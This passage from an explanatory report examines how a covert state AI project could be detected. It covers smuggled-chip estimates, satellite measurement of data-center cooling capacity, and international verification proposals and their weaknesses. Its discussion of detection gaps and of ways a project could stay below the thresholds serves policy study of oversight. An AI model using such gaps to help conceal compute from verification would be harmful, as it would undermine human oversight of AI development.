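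Even so, the range for the total is wide enough to support very different conclusions. At the low end, most of the smuggled chips have already turned up in a criminal case or an investigation, while at the high end, smugglers supplied more than half of China's AI computing power. The two ends differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, which would cost about $23 billion at the prices in the Supermicro case. Chip accounting can therefore show that a large hidden stock exists but leave its size uncertain by more than a leading AI company owns. Epoch AI compares its median estimate alone to xAI's entire stock.

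A state project might be harder to find than the trade in smuggled chips. Gray-market sellers have to advertise, and a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 stores that claimed to sell the chips. A government buying for itself would have no reason to advertise. But most of the smuggled chips probably went to many separate buyers, while a frontier project would need to use many chips together, which is easier to see. Investigators who catch one supplier can use its records to trace earlier sales and help measure a hidden stock, but often long after the chips have arrived. In the Supermicro indictment, the servers that prosecutors most clearly traced to China went there in April and May 2025, ten months before the arrest.

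### Fans, generators and substations

Large AI data centers are visible from space, mainly because chips give off so much heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find them by starting with news reports, permits and company statements, then searching satellite images for a large building with cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation nearby. This combination helps distinguish a data center from a warehouse, which may be just as big but doesn't need all three.

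The cooling equipment also shows roughly how many chips are inside. The researchers count the cooling units and measure their fans, then use product specifications to work out how much heat the units can remove. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat, so this gives the power the computers use. The researchers divide that by the power needed for each chip and its share of the server to get the number of chips. If they don't know the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was buying about three months earlier.

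One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two fans each, which suggests a capacity of about 210.5 megawatts. The water flow in a permit implies 211.7 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts the whole site at 199,000 H100-equivalents, 237 megawatts of computing equipment and a capital cost of $9 billion.

Most estimates are less exact than that. In theory, the real cooling capacity could be half or twice the estimate. Epoch AI's estimates of computing power were between 77 and 118 percent of the figures it could compare them with, but it had used some of those figures to adjust its model. Its further analysis suggests that 80 percent of estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 100 megawatts would usually be between 71 and 140. Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. The researchers once mistook the air coolers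 at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, and their model gave 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

Epoch AI's incomplete coverage is a bigger limitation than its error at each site. On December 3, 2026, it estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing power, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the rest is missing because the researchers concentrate on large, recent sites in the United States, not because it is secret. A data center's absence from the database is therefore very weak evidence that someone is hiding it. Even at known sites, the researchers often cannot tell who rents the computers.

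The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* studied sites in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee and found that company announcements did not always match what was on the ground. It focused on data centers of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may occupy ordinary buildings without the usual outdoor equipment. At Omaha's ratio of chips to power, a 50-megawatt site would hold about 42,000 H100-equivalents. A project costing $1 billion a year might draw about 25 megawatts, which would put it below that threshold.

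Satellites are therefore best at finding the largest projects, and they can find them early. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* notes that the biggest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Anyone who regularly photographs the area can see the land being cleared and the roofs going on long before the chips arrive.

Electricity records can confirm that a site is running, but they are less useful for showing what it does, since training a model and serving customers both use a lot of power. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would probably be difficult to tell these activities apart by power use alone if a government was trying to disguise them.

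### Following chips or following money

Scher and Thiergart are among the few researchers working out how countries could check each other's compliance with an agreement to limit AI. Inspectors under such an agreement would have far more access than anyone looking for a secret project has today. But these researchers have had to think hard about hidden projects, because one undetected violation could make the agreement worthless.

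*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six separate layers of checks, so that verification would still work if one failed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans at every mental task. The treaty would ban training runs larger than 10²⁴ operations, about one four-hundredth of the number used to train Grok 3. In *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040.

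The table lists each proposal's main method for finding hidden projects and any mention of financial intelligence (information from payments, bank records and company accounts) in its summary or main text.

| Proposal | Main ways to find hidden projects | Financial intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | Tracking chips from the factory, inspections, whistleblowers, interviews | Not in the summary |
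| Baker and colleagues | Whistleblowers, interviews, national intelligence | Not named; the examples of intelligence are human, cyber and signals |
| Scher and colleagues | Tracking chips, required reports, power monitoring, inspections, whistleblowers | Not named, but could be part of state intelligence gathering |
| Scher | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews | Named as a way to detect chip rentals and hiring |
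| AI 2040 | Tracking chips, inspections | Uses chip makers' customer records |

Only Scher (2026) explicitly mentions financial intelligence, and he gives it a modest role. He ranks eight ways to deal with covert projects by priority. Whistleblowers come first. Financial records appear under the second, watching organizations that already look suspicious, but not among his examples of how to discover a project that nobody suspects.

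This low weight seems reasonable. AI chips are scarce, specialized and made in a few places, so each one can help investigators find a project. A payment to a cloud company looks like millions of others, and a government that wants to hide a project usually has power over its own banks. Payment records become much more useful once investigators know whose payments to examine. The low weight also means that hiding a project's budget would give it little protection from these methods, since few of them begin by tracing money.

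Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers. They expect secret sites to be hard to find and better technology to let several data centers train one model together. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and other public information only as supplements to their six layers of verification. They concede that it is unclear how well the layers based on people, which are the quickest to set up, would work. A whistleblower program works only if someone involved is willing to talk.

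The AI Futures Project is the most specific about how much a state could hide. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the project thinks the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. Most are in very large data centers, and sales records would lead to many of the others. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, listing questions for further research, quotes a related estimate that China, starting a year before the agreement, could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating.

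The smuggling figures suggest that this estimate is optimistic. Epoch AI's median estimate includes about 380,000 smuggled H100-equivalents that no documented case covers, or 1.7 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. That share is already above the top of the range, despite export controls meant to keep such chips out of China. The comparison isn't exact, because the smuggling went on for more than a year and the scenario assumes competent US enforcement. But the scenario's estimate depends heavily on that enforcement, which does not yet exist. The AI Futures Project says that its team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains very uncertain.

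Three of the five proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. The AI Futures Project wants to delay it. Both groups have an incentive to believe that countries could detect cheating, but also to look hard for loopholes, because they think a successful secret project could be catastrophic. Their doubts about detection are therefore more persuasive than their optimism.

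### Large projects and small experiments

All five proposals depend on frontier AI needing many chips. Baker and colleagues limit their study to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. Phones and home computers are a poor substitute, because no government could secretly organize enough of them. *AI 2040* estimates that training one frontier model on them would take 5 to 10 percent of all those in the world, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

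Research into better methods can be much smaller. Scher cites a study of the technical advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek's V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 in 2025, an amount that would not stand out in a university's accounts, let alone a state's. The draft treaty would let anyone keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips this small, which is why the treaty would restrict some research as well as hardware.

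The need to test most ideas at scale is a fairly strong reason to expect that a secret AI program would have to grow before it could match the leading companies. Scher notes that many ideas work in small experiments but fail in large ones, and that several of the most important advances bring different benefits at different scales. A team that wanted to know whether its idea worked at the frontier would need many more chips, which would make it easier to detect. Some readers of *AI 2040* objected that researchers might find a method efficient enough to produce a dangerous AI on modest hardware. If they did, counting chips would no longer be much help.

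Detection methods that rely on people may get weaker as AI systems take over more of the research. A project that once needed 500 researchers might need 50, with copies of an AI model doing the rest. That would leave fewer people who might talk, fewer salaries to trace and fewer scientists whose absence colleagues would notice. The project would still need chips to run the AI models, so investigators would have to depend more on counting hardware.
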